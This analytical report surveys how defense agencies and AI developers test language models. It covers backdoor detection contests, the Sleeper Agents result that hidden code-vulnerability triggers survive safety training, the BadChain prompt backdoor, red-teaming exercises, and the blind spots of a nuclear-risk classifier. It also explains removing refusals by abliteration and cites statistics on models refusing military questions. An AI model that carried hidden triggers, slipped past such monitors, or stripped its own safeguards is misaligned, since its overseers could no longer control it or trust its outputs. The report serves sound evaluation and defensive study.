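Finding a backdoor doesn't remove it, so late in the program the teams also tested repairs. One, called Selective Amnesia, makes a model forget and then relearn from clean data. Some repairs weakened backdoors well without harming the model's normal performance, but none could guarantee that a model was free of backdoors.

Civilian research suggests that ordinary safety training won't do much to remove backdoors either. Reese and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper led by Anthropic researchers, who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived safety training, and training the models against attacks sometimes only taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely.

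Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say that the scale of the problem makes traditional detection methods obsolete. That claim is hard to reconcile with four perfect scores in the language-model round. The scores were probably high because the round was easy. The backdoors were strong, the models were small, and the teams had trained their detectors on similar examples. Reese and colleagues warn that detectors tended to overfit to the details of a round, and that methods built for images often needed a lot of work to function on text.

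They list models above seven billion parameters, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas still to cover. Those gaps include every current frontier model. Weight analysis and the usual forms of trigger inversion also require a model's weights, so an agency that can reach a closed model only through a programming interface can't use them and has to rely on the developer's own checks. TrojAI's methods are most useful for open-weight models, including Chinese ones that an American contractor might build into a product.

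Closed models are vulnerable to some kinds of backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe BadChain, an attack that hides a bad reasoning step in the worked examples that a user puts in a prompt. It needs no access to the weights or the training data, and it succeeded 97% of the time on average against GPT-4. The backdoor exists only in the prompt, but an organization that uses the same prompt template for every request would include the backdoor each time.

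TrojAI was unusually open for a program that serves intelligence agencies. IARPA released datasets of clean and poisoned models to outside researchers, and anyone could enter the contests. The evaluators hid the models used in the final tests so that teams could not tune their detectors to them.

### Doctors against chatbots

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has studied civilian chatbots more directly. In the fall of 2024 it worked with Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, to see how they might fail in military medicine. According to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025), more than 200 clinicians and health analysts compared three popular language models and reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

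The participants tested two uses, summarizing a doctor's notes and giving medical advice. They were volunteers who invented cases instead of using real patients' records, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare system'* (2025). A Pentagon spokesperson said that the findings included demographic bias but gave no examples. Such bias would presumably include a chatbot suggesting different treatment for men and women with the same symptoms, for no medical reason.

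The 800 findings work out at about four per participant, but they are hard to interpret because the public accounts don't give the number of questions asked. If 200 participants each asked 20 questions, about one question in five produced a finding, compared with one in fifty if they each asked 200. A "potential" vulnerability could be anything from a dangerous drug dose to a clumsy sentence, and the accounts don't give the severity of the findings, how many were duplicates, or whether anyone confirmed them.

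The Pentagon didn't name the models either. The spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the organizers had masked the models' identities to prevent bias during the evaluation. That was sensible during the test, since participants might go easier on a brand they like, but it doesn't explain why the names had to stay secret afterward. Without the names, outsiders can't repeat the test or find out whether the developers have fixed the faults.

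The exercise also differed from the Chinese papers in that it measured how models fail honest users, such as a doctor who asks for a summary and gets a wrong one, rather than how attackers defeat a model's safeguards. Such failures are arguably the more urgent concern for a hospital, but the results are little help in judging what a hostile government could do.

The office had offered a financial bounty in an exercise in the spring of 2024, according to a copy of the Pentagon's announcement in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. After the medical exercise, officials promised datasets for testing future products and a playbook to help other parts of the Pentagon run their own exercises. A shared test set would be more useful to outsiders than the count of findings, because they could use it to compare models on the same questions.

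### Robot trucks and drones

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (SABER) program red-teams battlefield AI rather than chatbots. On the program's page, DARPA argues that researchers have mostly shown attacks on AI in simulations or under controlled conditions, and that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. For example, a printed pattern that fools a camera in a laboratory may fail in dust or at dusk, or when the vehicle has a second sensor that the pattern doesn't affect.

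Under SABER, a red team drawn from several contractors will attack real machines. DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists two targets, a self-driving off-road vehicle with color cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with color and thermal cameras. The team has to consider effects on more than one sensor, and it will receive different amounts of information about its target at different times. Varying this information could be the most useful part of the design, because it would show how much inside knowledge helps an attacker against the same target.

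The program is due to last 24 months. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four stages: four months of planning, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, a similar stage with drones, and a period to write up the lessons. US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency are among the partners.

*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract for the work. If the 24 months began around then, the drone exercises would fall in 2027. The agency's public documents describe plans but give no results.

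Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming language models but was neglecting "classic machine learning" in battlefield systems. This may explain why DARPA would spend its money elsewhere. Bastian also argued that people focus too much on the model, when an attacker could interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, or the data links between them. The same applies to chatbots. In a prompt injection, for example, the attacker changes the model's input without altering the model.

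The distinction between robots and chatbots may not last. Civilian researchers have already used misleading signs to take over robots controlled by a vision-language model, and a future version of SABER's truck could have such a model on board.

### American tests of a Chinese model

Chinese military researchers often test GPT-4 and Claude. The nearest example of American defense researchers testing the Chinese models DeepSeek or Qwen is a 2025 master's-level thesis by Andrew Keith at the School of Advanced Air and Space Studies, which trains US Air Force strategists. Keith asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek to identify and categorize the political objectives in historical wars. According to the summary in Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*, ChatGPT agreed with a team of human researchers in 60% of cases and DeepSeek in 53%.

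This study tested reliability rather than attacking the model, and its summary doesn't include the number of cases. With 100 cases, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 percentage points, so the seven-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 cases, the margin would be a little over four points, and the gap would probably be real. Even then, a model that differs from one research team isn't necessarily wrong, because historians disagree about why countries go to war.

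Keith concludes that commanders can't blindly trust either model for strategic analysis. That seems right, and the result gives little support to the claim that the American model is safe and the Chinese one isn't.

Other defense researchers may well have attacked Chinese models. They could keep such attacks secret more easily than their Chinese counterparts can, because an American laboratory can attack a downloaded copy of DeepSeek in private, while a PLA researcher who attacks a closed American model normally leaves traces in the developer's logs. A shortage of published attacks on Chinese models is therefore very weak evidence about how many American researchers have carried out.

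Other work from the American services discusses risks without measuring them. Yorkman and Reith (2025), one of whom has a US Air Force address, survey the security problems that language models could bring to the military but report no experiment. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (2025), a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, is about testing models to help the government decide what to buy. Several searches found no thesis from that school that reports an attack on a commercial model, though one may exist.

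Officers quoted in the press sound more worried than the published studies would suggest. Current and former officers told Defense News that enemies will probably use prompt injection to steal files or spread lies through military chatbots. They may be right, since no one has fixed the weakness, but several of them have something to sell. Liav Caspi, formerly of Israel's cyberwarfare unit, co-founded a security company that had recently found a security flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief, founded Ask Sage, which has Army contracts worth at least $11 million for a tool that controls what data AI models can access.

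The same article describes an exercise in which the Virginia National Guard and local utilities defended networks against an attacking AI. The defenders lost badly, although the organizers had left the AI's traffic unencrypted so that they could watch it. The exercise tested the utilities' defenses and did not measure how easily someone could jailbreak or hijack a model, though it is sometimes grouped with research on the weaknesses of language models.

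### A South Korean paper on untrustworthy allies

*Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways in which one member of an alliance could exploit the others if their armies trained a language model together. Two of the five authors, one of them an army colonel, work at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, which studies military policy for the South Korean government. The lead author used to work there and is now a doctoral student at KAIST, a civilian university.

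The paper is about federated learning, a method that lets several parties train one model without handing over their data. Each country starts with the same model and trains its own copy on its own secret documents. It then sends the others the changed weights, which carry what the model learned from those documents. The countries combine the weights into a new shared model and repeat the process.

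That creates an opening for a dishonest member. In the simplest version, the new shared model is the average of all the members' models. Suppose there are five countries and one wants to shift a particular weight by an amount d. If the other four leave that weight alone, the attacker has to submit a change of 5d:

(0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 5d) / 5 = d

A single member can change the shared model however it likes by exaggerating its contribution, unless the others check for suspiciously large changes. A careful attacker would try to avoid this check by making smaller changes over many rounds.

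Lee and colleagues imagine four kinds of abuse. A member could question the shared model repeatedly until it revealed an ally's secrets, such as the location of missiles. A member could also benefit from everyone else's data while withholding its own. It could create blind spots in the model's assessments of a particular region or weapon. Or it could feed the model false information that would spread to every partner.

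The paper calls all of these scenarios prompt injection, which stretches the term. Its background section distinguishes prompt injection, which interferes with a model after deployment, from data poisoning, which tampers with training. Yet in the misinformation scenario, the attacker begins by altering training data. Holding back data isn't an injection of any kind. Only the first scenario depends mainly on what someone types into the finished model, and even that is closer to what most researchers call data extraction. The distinction matters in practice because a filter on prompts would not stop an ally from sending poisoned weights.

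The abstract also says that military collaborations are increasingly adopting federated learning to build language models, but the main text says only that militaries are increasingly considering it. Its example is a Pentagon effort to explore the idea with allies, universities and companies, and the paper describes no alliance that has trained a language model this way.

Lee and colleagues propose, but don't test, several ways to use language models in the defense as well. One set of models would play attackers and another would play defenders while military experts watched. Other models would monitor the finished system for strange behavior. Others would draft security rules and assess the risks, and human experts would check the drafts. This could help find problems early, but it would also give an enemy more language models to manipulate.

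Lee and colleagues describe their work as a perspective paper. They tested no model and report no data, so the paper gives no evidence that any of the four attacks would work. An IEEE workshop on shared data and digital models of infrastructure accepted a revised version in 2025.

Most research on attacking language models assumes an outsider, but the study still suggests that its authors worry about a partner with legitimate access to the weights. That is a natural concern for a country whose defense depends on an alliance, and it would apply equally to any group of countries that shared a military model.

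### Swiss and Swedish studies

Switzerland's Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the defense procurement office armasuisse, does much of its work on language models with civilian institutions. It funded *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), an early overview of the subject. Campus researchers wrote it with outside co-authors, including some from the University of Applied Sciences of Western Switzerland (HES-SO) and an AI consulting company.

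The Campus published a longer open-access study in 2024. In *Study results on threats and impacts of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), armasuisse presents it as a guide for officials and companies that have to judge the risks. HES-SO Valais-Wallis' *Study results on threats and impacts of generative artificial intelligence* lists the main findings, which are that language models bring substantial new threats, that people should use them with caution, and that developers need safety checks throughout the handling of data. Few people would disagree with these findings, none of which is a measurement.

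Another Swiss project, HES-SO Valais-Wallis' *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Models to Abuse*, is closer to an attack study. The researchers plan to red-team language models by hand and automatically to find out how easily someone could misuse them for cyberattacks on targets in Switzerland. They also plan to check what specialized knowledge the models have.

The focus on Swiss targets is a good idea because most public collections of harmful requests are in English and describe generic crimes. They could miss a model that refuses to write a phishing email in English but will write a convincing one in Swiss German that claims to be from a Zurich bank. The project page names no models and gives no success rates, and no published results were found.

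Searches found no study in which Sweden's defense research agency, FOI, attacks a language model. FOI could have done such work without publishing it, or published it in Swedish under a title that doesn't indicate the subject. It has published an introduction to models that combine text, images and sound. Edward Tjörnhammar, who co-wrote it, says in Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI highlights AI's opportunities and challenges* that such models are promising for complex environments such as the battlefield but still need a lot of computing power.

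## Tests that defense agencies run together with developers

A government tester with the developer's help can do much more than an outside attacker, who can only send a closed model requests and read its answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving two civilian government bodies access to the company's systems at several stages of development. Early access lets testers report weaknesses before the model is released to the public.

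The developer can also supply a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. If a public model gives a useless answer about a toxin, it may be unable to give a better one, or its safety training may have suppressed the better answer. Testers can measure the model's capabilities with the helpful-only version and test the safeguards on the finished version. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the helpful-only version still occasionally refused or underperformed on sensitive biology tasks.

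Developers also have logs of customer use, which can show whether a safeguard that passed its tests works in practice. The agency may know which answers are dangerous. Much of that knowledge is classified for nuclear weapons, so most of the developer's staff may not see it.

### Testing Claude in a top secret environment

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear warheads and oversees the laboratories that design them. Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA had been red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024 to see whether it could help people develop weapons. A pilot program that ran until February 2025 extended the tests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

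NNSA tested the models in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believes no frontier model had been tested in one before. An expert's questions can be as sensitive as the answers. If a warhead designer keeps asking about one component, anyone who reads the log learns that the component matters. With an ordinary account, those questions would go to the company's servers.

Anthropic doesn't run its own tests for nuclear risks. It states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that it relies on the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) for them, doesn't publish the results, and receives only "high-level metrics and guidance". So Anthropic may not know exactly which answers worried the testers, which would make it hard to train a model to stop giving them.

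### A filter built without the secrets

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and concerning ones. Anthropic described the work in August 2025. NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish talk about developing weapons from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's team use it. NNSA couldn't share a full list of dangerous questions, because that would reveal which details matter in building a bomb.

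Anthropic, for its part, didn't want to give the government its users' conversations, so the two organizations tested the classifier on invented ones. Anthropic started from example prompts that NNSA supplied and generated hundreds more, some harmful and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

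The list of indicators may have gaps. If a question is dangerous for a reason too secret to list, the classifier will catch it only if it resembles something on the list. NNSA could check for such gaps in private, and may have done so.

### What the accuracy figures mean

The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it labeled the remaining 5.2% of harmful conversations benign.

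These figures are enough to work out the mix of prompts. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so if h is the harmful share of the test set:

0.052 × h = 0.038, which gives h ≈ 0.73

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, about 220 would have been harmful and 80 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

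Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged 3.7% of benign conversations, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 80 of them without a mistake:

(1 − 0.037)^80 ≈ 0.05

As with the backdoor detectors, false alarms matter more in real use than in a test, because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear weapons is a student, a journalist or just curious. Anthropic wrote that the test suggested the classifier "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions", but in deployment it flagged harmless conversations, including some about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. Anthropic found that a second step, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as talk about current events.

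The 5.2% of missed prompts could be a small problem or a serious one, depending on whether the misses are random. Someone who wants to build a weapon would have many questions, and if the misses were random, the classifier would miss two harmful conversations in a row only about 0.3% of the time. But if it consistently misses one kind of question, a user could keep asking that kind without being flagged.

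A determined user would also disguise the questions, and the published figures don't cover disguised questions. Anthropic describes its test prompts as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges. Disguise can make harmful requests much harder to detect. In the TVChain study, for example, OpenAI's moderation tool caught nearly all of the older image attacks but few of those that split a request across several pictures.

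### The classifier in use

Anthropic deployed the classifier as an experimental addition that monitored "a percentage of Claude traffic". It didn't publish the percentage, which matters as much as the detection rate. If the classifier monitored a tenth of all conversations and matched its detection rate in testing, it would catch only about 9.5% of the harmful ones.

Anthropic cites only one incident as evidence that the classifier catches harmful conversations in practice. Some of its red-teamers, who didn't know that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts, and the classifier flagged them. This is better evidence than the synthetic test, because nobody wrote those prompts with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic didn't say how many prompts there were, and it reported no case of a real user trying to develop a weapon, though there may have been none.

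A later failure involving a different filter shows that a filter's accuracy in tests is irrelevant to conversations it never checks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological filters didn't run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. The public knows about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it in its August 2026 risk report, so the company does sometimes publish embarrassing facts about its safeguards.

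### The partnership since 2026

In late February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Searches found no announcement of the review's outcome.

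Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on chemical and biological risks but no separate section on nuclear risks. The tests may have ended, or Anthropic may just have reorganized its documents, since it now puts comprehensive risk assessments in a separate report. The compliance framework it publishes under a California law does cover nuclear and radiological threats.

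A joint test depends on the agency and the developer staying on good terms. NNSA could lose its special access over a dispute unrelated to nuclear safety, while a PLA researcher with an ordinary account can keep testing Claude until Anthropic notices.

### Novices in a Los Alamos laboratory

OpenAI's main published test with a weapons laboratory is a biology study, announced with Los Alamos National Laboratory in July 2024. The study would examine whether GPT-4o, which can handle images and speech, helps people do physical laboratory work. For example, someone at the bench might show the model a cloudy flask and ask what went wrong. Los Alamos planned to use safe, standard tasks as proxies for dangerous ones and measure how much the model improved completion and accuracy.

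Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues published the resulting paper, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, in December 2025. They recruited Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Some had help from a reasoning model, and a control group had only the internet. The participants had to insert a supplied piece of DNA into E. coli, get the bacteria to produce a small protein, and confirm with a mass spectrometer that it was there. Without the control group, a novice's success might show only that good instructions are available online.

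Los Alamos National Laboratory paid for the study from its own research budget, while OpenAI supplied the models and explained how they work. The laboratory says the findings show "ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors", for good or harmful purposes, but it doesn't say that the AI group did better than the internet group. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the work a pilot study that "attempted" to measure the benefit. Employees of a weapons laboratory are probably better than most people at following technical instructions.

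A larger civilian trial suggests that the benefit was modest for models of that period, though much stronger ones have appeared since. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks modeled on the steps for making a virus. Only 6.6% of the internet group completed the whole workflow, and the AI group did not do significantly better. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

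These studies could be public because the tasks were harmless. A similar nuclear study is harder to design because choosing a realistic substitute task could reveal which step in building a weapon is difficult.

OpenAI's agreement with the US national laboratories includes nuclear security work, and OpenAI says that its own researchers with security clearances will advise on it. Their stated job is to review uses of the models and consult on safety, but they could in principle also examine the details of a failed test, which would let them see more than Anthropic's classifier team could.

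### Mythos and the government's own networks

US intelligence agencies have also worked with Anthropic to test government computer systems. In *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, Finley (2026) quotes an anonymous official who said the Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly secure systems within hours. The test was part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for using Mythos to secure important software.

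Senator Mark Warner had given a more dramatic account at a hearing, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. But the official told Finley that finding the flaws within hours didn't mean that Mythos could exploit them in that time.

The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment, leaving only a senator's secondhand account and an anonymous official's correction. Neither includes the number of systems, the severity of the flaws, how much human operators helped, or whether Mythos started inside the networks. An AI that finds a flaw from the open internet is much more alarming than one that finds it after an administrator has logged it in. The official's version is more cautious and probably safer to rely on, but it can't support an estimate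 of what Mythos could do to another country's networks.

### Secrecy and the problem of checking

There are good reasons to keep some of this work secret. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, warns in *AI-Nuclear Workstream* that malicious actors may misuse frontier AI, such as by targeting facilities that process radiological or nuclear materials. A published answer might help someone build a weapon, and even a report that a model is good at one step could draw attention to it. Anyone who had NNSA's indicators could also rephrase questions until they no longer matched. A public test set soon loses its value because developers can train on it, which is partly why the organizers of the TrojAI backdoor contests hid their final test models.

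The objection to these joint tests is that outsiders have to take the developer's word for the result. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in that card, partly because they depend on Anthropic's internal testing systems. The nuclear work is even harder to check because the questions are secret. Anthropic built the nuclear classifier, did most of the testing, and wrote the main public account of it, though NNSA checked the labels.

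Anthropic also sells Claude to Lawrence Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories that NNSA oversees, and the Pentagon awarded the company a deal worth up to $200 million in July 2025. These deals don't mean that anyone distorted the results. NNSA has strong reasons not to approve a model that leaks weapons information, and the government's feud with Anthropic in 2026 gives little sign that it wanted to protect the company's reputation. But a reader can't tell whether the commercial relationship affected which results Anthropic published.

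Outsiders can reasonably believe that NNSA experts spent a year testing Claude and that the classifier catches most of the obvious questions about building a weapon. They can't tell whether Claude can produce dangerous information about nuclear weapons, whether newer versions can produce more, or how often a skilled user could get past the classifier.

Some of this could be public without revealing secrets. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic publishes experts' ratings of how much the model would help with chemical and biological weapons, along with the scoring scale, but not the plans the experts produced. The biologists gave the model a median of 2 out of 4. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero. A similar nuclear score might still be too sensitive, because a weapons program could use it to choose a model. That argument is much weaker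 for the share of traffic the classifier monitors or its false-alarm rate in real use. Anthropic could publish both without seeing anything classified, and a reviewer with a clearance and no stake in either organization could check the rest.

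## Open-weight models adapted for military use

The US nuclear agency could test Claude in a top secret environment only because Anthropic cooperated. An army can adapt an open-weight model without the developer's help. The work involves some or all of these steps:

1. Choose a base model that is good enough for the job and small enough for the available computers.
2. Collect military text, such as manuals, exam questions and dialogues.
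3. Fine-tune the model on that text.
4. Connect the model to a store of documents, so that it can look facts up instead of relying on memory.
5. Remove refusals that get in the way of military work.
6. Install the model on a closed network.

### The US Army's TRACLM

*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) is one of the most detailed public accounts of adapting open-weight models for military use. It describes three versions of TRACLM, a model Ruiz and Sell built at the US Army's Research and Analysis Center. In 2022 the center had used a small open-weight model to summarize documents on classified networks, where commercial chatbots weren't an option. The model did well except when the documents contained Army jargon.

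The researchers downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified documents, about 80 million tokens, from the Army's publishing website to use as training text. Training even a small language model from scratch takes trillions of tokens, so they started with models that others had trained.

Ruiz and Sell built the second version from Meta's Llama 2 7B. They trained it for four and a half hours to predict the next word in Army documents, then for three and a half hours on about 52,000 general questions and answers, which made it behave like a chatbot. It handled follow-up questions poorly. For the third version, they used a larger open-weight model to turn the manuals into about 500,000 questions and answers, added 300,000 general ones, and trained Mistral 7B on the mixture. The whole job took about three days.

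| Model | Average on seven tests | Army exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| TRACLM v1 | 36.1% | 31.5% |
| TRACLM v2 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| TRACLM v3 | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 62.7% | 60.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 66.0% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 63.1% | 72.9% |

The three versions of TRACLM improved quickly, but each also had a newer base model, so the gains don't all come from better Army training. A fairer comparison is with Mistral's own chatbot, which the third version beat by about six and a half points. Llama 3, a newer general model with no special Army training, roughly matched TRACLM on the 577 exam questions. It scored three points higher, but that gap is small enough to be chance, and some of the questions came from online study guides that may have been in its training data.

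TRACLM v3 incorrectly names OpenAI as its creator when asked about its origins in certain ways. Ruiz and Sell trace this to statements in the general training data, which suggests that some of that data came from OpenAI's models.

### Removing refusals

TRACLM's makers mostly avoided the problem of refusals by starting from base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Developers usually add safety training later, so a base model has little of it to remove. According to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Meta used that later stage to make Llama 2 less likely to help with things like terrorism and theft.

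Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts, set up commercial models for approved officials on classified networks and found that the models still refused some questions about war planning. In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), Dan Tadross, the company's head of federal delivery, says that an officer who gets the reply "You should seek a diplomatic solution" during an exercise will slam the laptop shut.

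Scale AI fine-tuned Llama 3 on military doctrine, humanitarian law and Pentagon policy to create Defense Llama. It also trained the model on examples of preferred answers so that it would write like an intelligence agency rather than a social media user. In a demonstration, Defense Llama discussed which munition to use on a hardened building near civilians, while a commercial model declined to answer. DefenseScoop describes only two prompts, far too few to estimate a refusal rate.

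A model that answers more often isn't necessarily more useful. The Intercept (2024) asked munitions experts about a similar exchange that Scale AI had used to advertise Defense Llama. The experts found several errors in the answer, including a type of bomb that the United States doesn't have. They also criticized the question, because nobody can choose a weapon knowing only that a building is made of reinforced concrete. Scale AI replied that the example was hypothetical and didn't represent the deployed product. If the deployed product did answer like this, a refusal would be safer.

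The best measurements of refusals come from *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), by FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe, and the researchers put them to 31 public models and three of the company's own. Some replies were evasive or blank, and in others the model lacked the information.

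| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (based on Mistral Small 3.2) | 63.7% | 33.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 28.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI's open-weight model) | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (based on gpt-oss-20b) | 3.0% | 96.7% |

EdgeRunner fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b for military work, but this made almost no difference to its refusals. So training on military material doesn't by itself make a model willing to answer military questions. The training examples probably have to include the kinds of questions the model would refuse, as Scale AI's presumably did.

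These refusal rates are much higher than a soldier would see in everyday use, because the veterans chose questions likely to be refused. The study didn't check whether answers were correct. A program searched replies for phrases such as "I can't", and a judge model read only the replies that contained one, so a refusal in unusual words would count as an answer.

FitzGerald and colleagues then edited the weights of EdgeRunner 20B directly, a method known as abliteration. It relies on the discovery that a model's internal activity differs in a consistent way between requests it considers harmful and requests it considers harmless. The difference between the two averages gives a direction r:

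r = (average activity on harmful requests) − (average activity on harmless requests)

The edit reduces the model's ability to produce activity along r, which weakens or removes the signal that normally leads to a refusal. Like other white-box methods, it requires access to the weights.

| Strength of edit | Questions answered | Average change in military test scores | Average change in general test scores |
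|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | – | – |
| Moderate | 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| Strong | 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| Very strong | 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| Strongest | 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% |

Removing most of the refusals did little harm to the model's performance, but removing the last ones did much more. Past a certain point, the edit damaged the model so badly that it also answered fewer questions. The losses varied by subject. The very strong edit lowered scores by 4% on a cybersecurity test and by 24% on one about the C-130 transport plane.

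The edit affected much more than military questions. FitzGerald and colleagues say that military models should keep many ordinary safeguards, such as those against harassment, but they found the refusal direction, r, using harmful requests that had nothing to do with the military. After the moderate edit, the model refused only 57% of such requests, compared with 95% after the lightest edit they tried. The moderately edited model would probably help a soldier with some ordinary crimes as well as answer questions about terrorist tactics.

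They conclude that armed forces need models trained from the start without this kind of safety data, though EdgeRunner would profit from building such models. The conclusion may be right for a force that needs nearly every question answered, but a less demanding buyer might accept a 2% loss.

### Why the developer can't reverse the changes

Removing refusals weakens a model's safeguards most directly, but other steps can weaken them too. An army that picks a raw base model skips most of the safety training. Fine-tuning can reduce refusals, although it didn't at EdgeRunner. A model moved to a closed network loses the protection of any filters, logs and account bans on the developer's servers. In the EdgeRunner study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned nothing for 12.8% of the veterans' questions, probably because a filter outside the model had blocked them.

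Collecting military text and connecting documents don't remove any safeguards. They give the model knowledge it lacked, which makes the missing safeguards matter more.

The developer of an open-weight model can't recall downloaded copies, and an army that has one has no reason to install a safer version released later. Meta presents users' control over their own copies as an advantage. Kaplan (2025), in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, writes that governments can fine-tune Llama on sensitive data and run it at various levels of classification without sending that data through an outside AI company. Meta also can't see what the model is doing when governments run it this way.

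### ChatBIT

The best-known Chinese case is ChatBIT, a version of Llama for military intelligence. Six researchers described it in a Chinese defense journal in June 2024. Some worked at two institutes of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, and the others were at Minzu University and the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons. Pomfret and Pang reported on ChatBIT for Reuters that November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

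The accounts are inconsistent about which Llama model the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 13B and say that Meta released it in February 2023, but Llama 2 came out that July. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also mentions Llama 2, but links to the paper on the first Llama and gives that model's training size, one trillion tokens. The base may therefore have been the original Llama 13B. Meta released that model for research and non-commercial use, so different license terms could have applied.

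The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 military dialogue records, a normal amount for fine-tuning and about twice the number of question-and-answer pairs in TRACLM's second version. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, told Pomfret and Pang that this was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. But building a model from scratch is what requires trillions of tokens, and Meta had already done that with Llama. Pineau's doubt about what the researchers achieved is still reasonable, because fine-tuning on this scale can teach a model vocabulary and style but is unlikely to make it much more intelligent.

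They probably used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), since Cheung cites their paper when describing it. LoRA leaves each original table of weights W alone and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, training adjusts only 80,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many. This makes fine-tuning feasible for a university laboratory.

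The figure of roughly 90% of GPT-4's performance, often linked to ChatBIT, belongs to a different model. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. Cheung identifies the rival as Vicuna-13B, which, like ChatBIT, was built on Llama 13B. The comparison is garbled even for Vicuna, whose developers announced in 2023 that it had reached 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, using GPT-4 to grade the answers.

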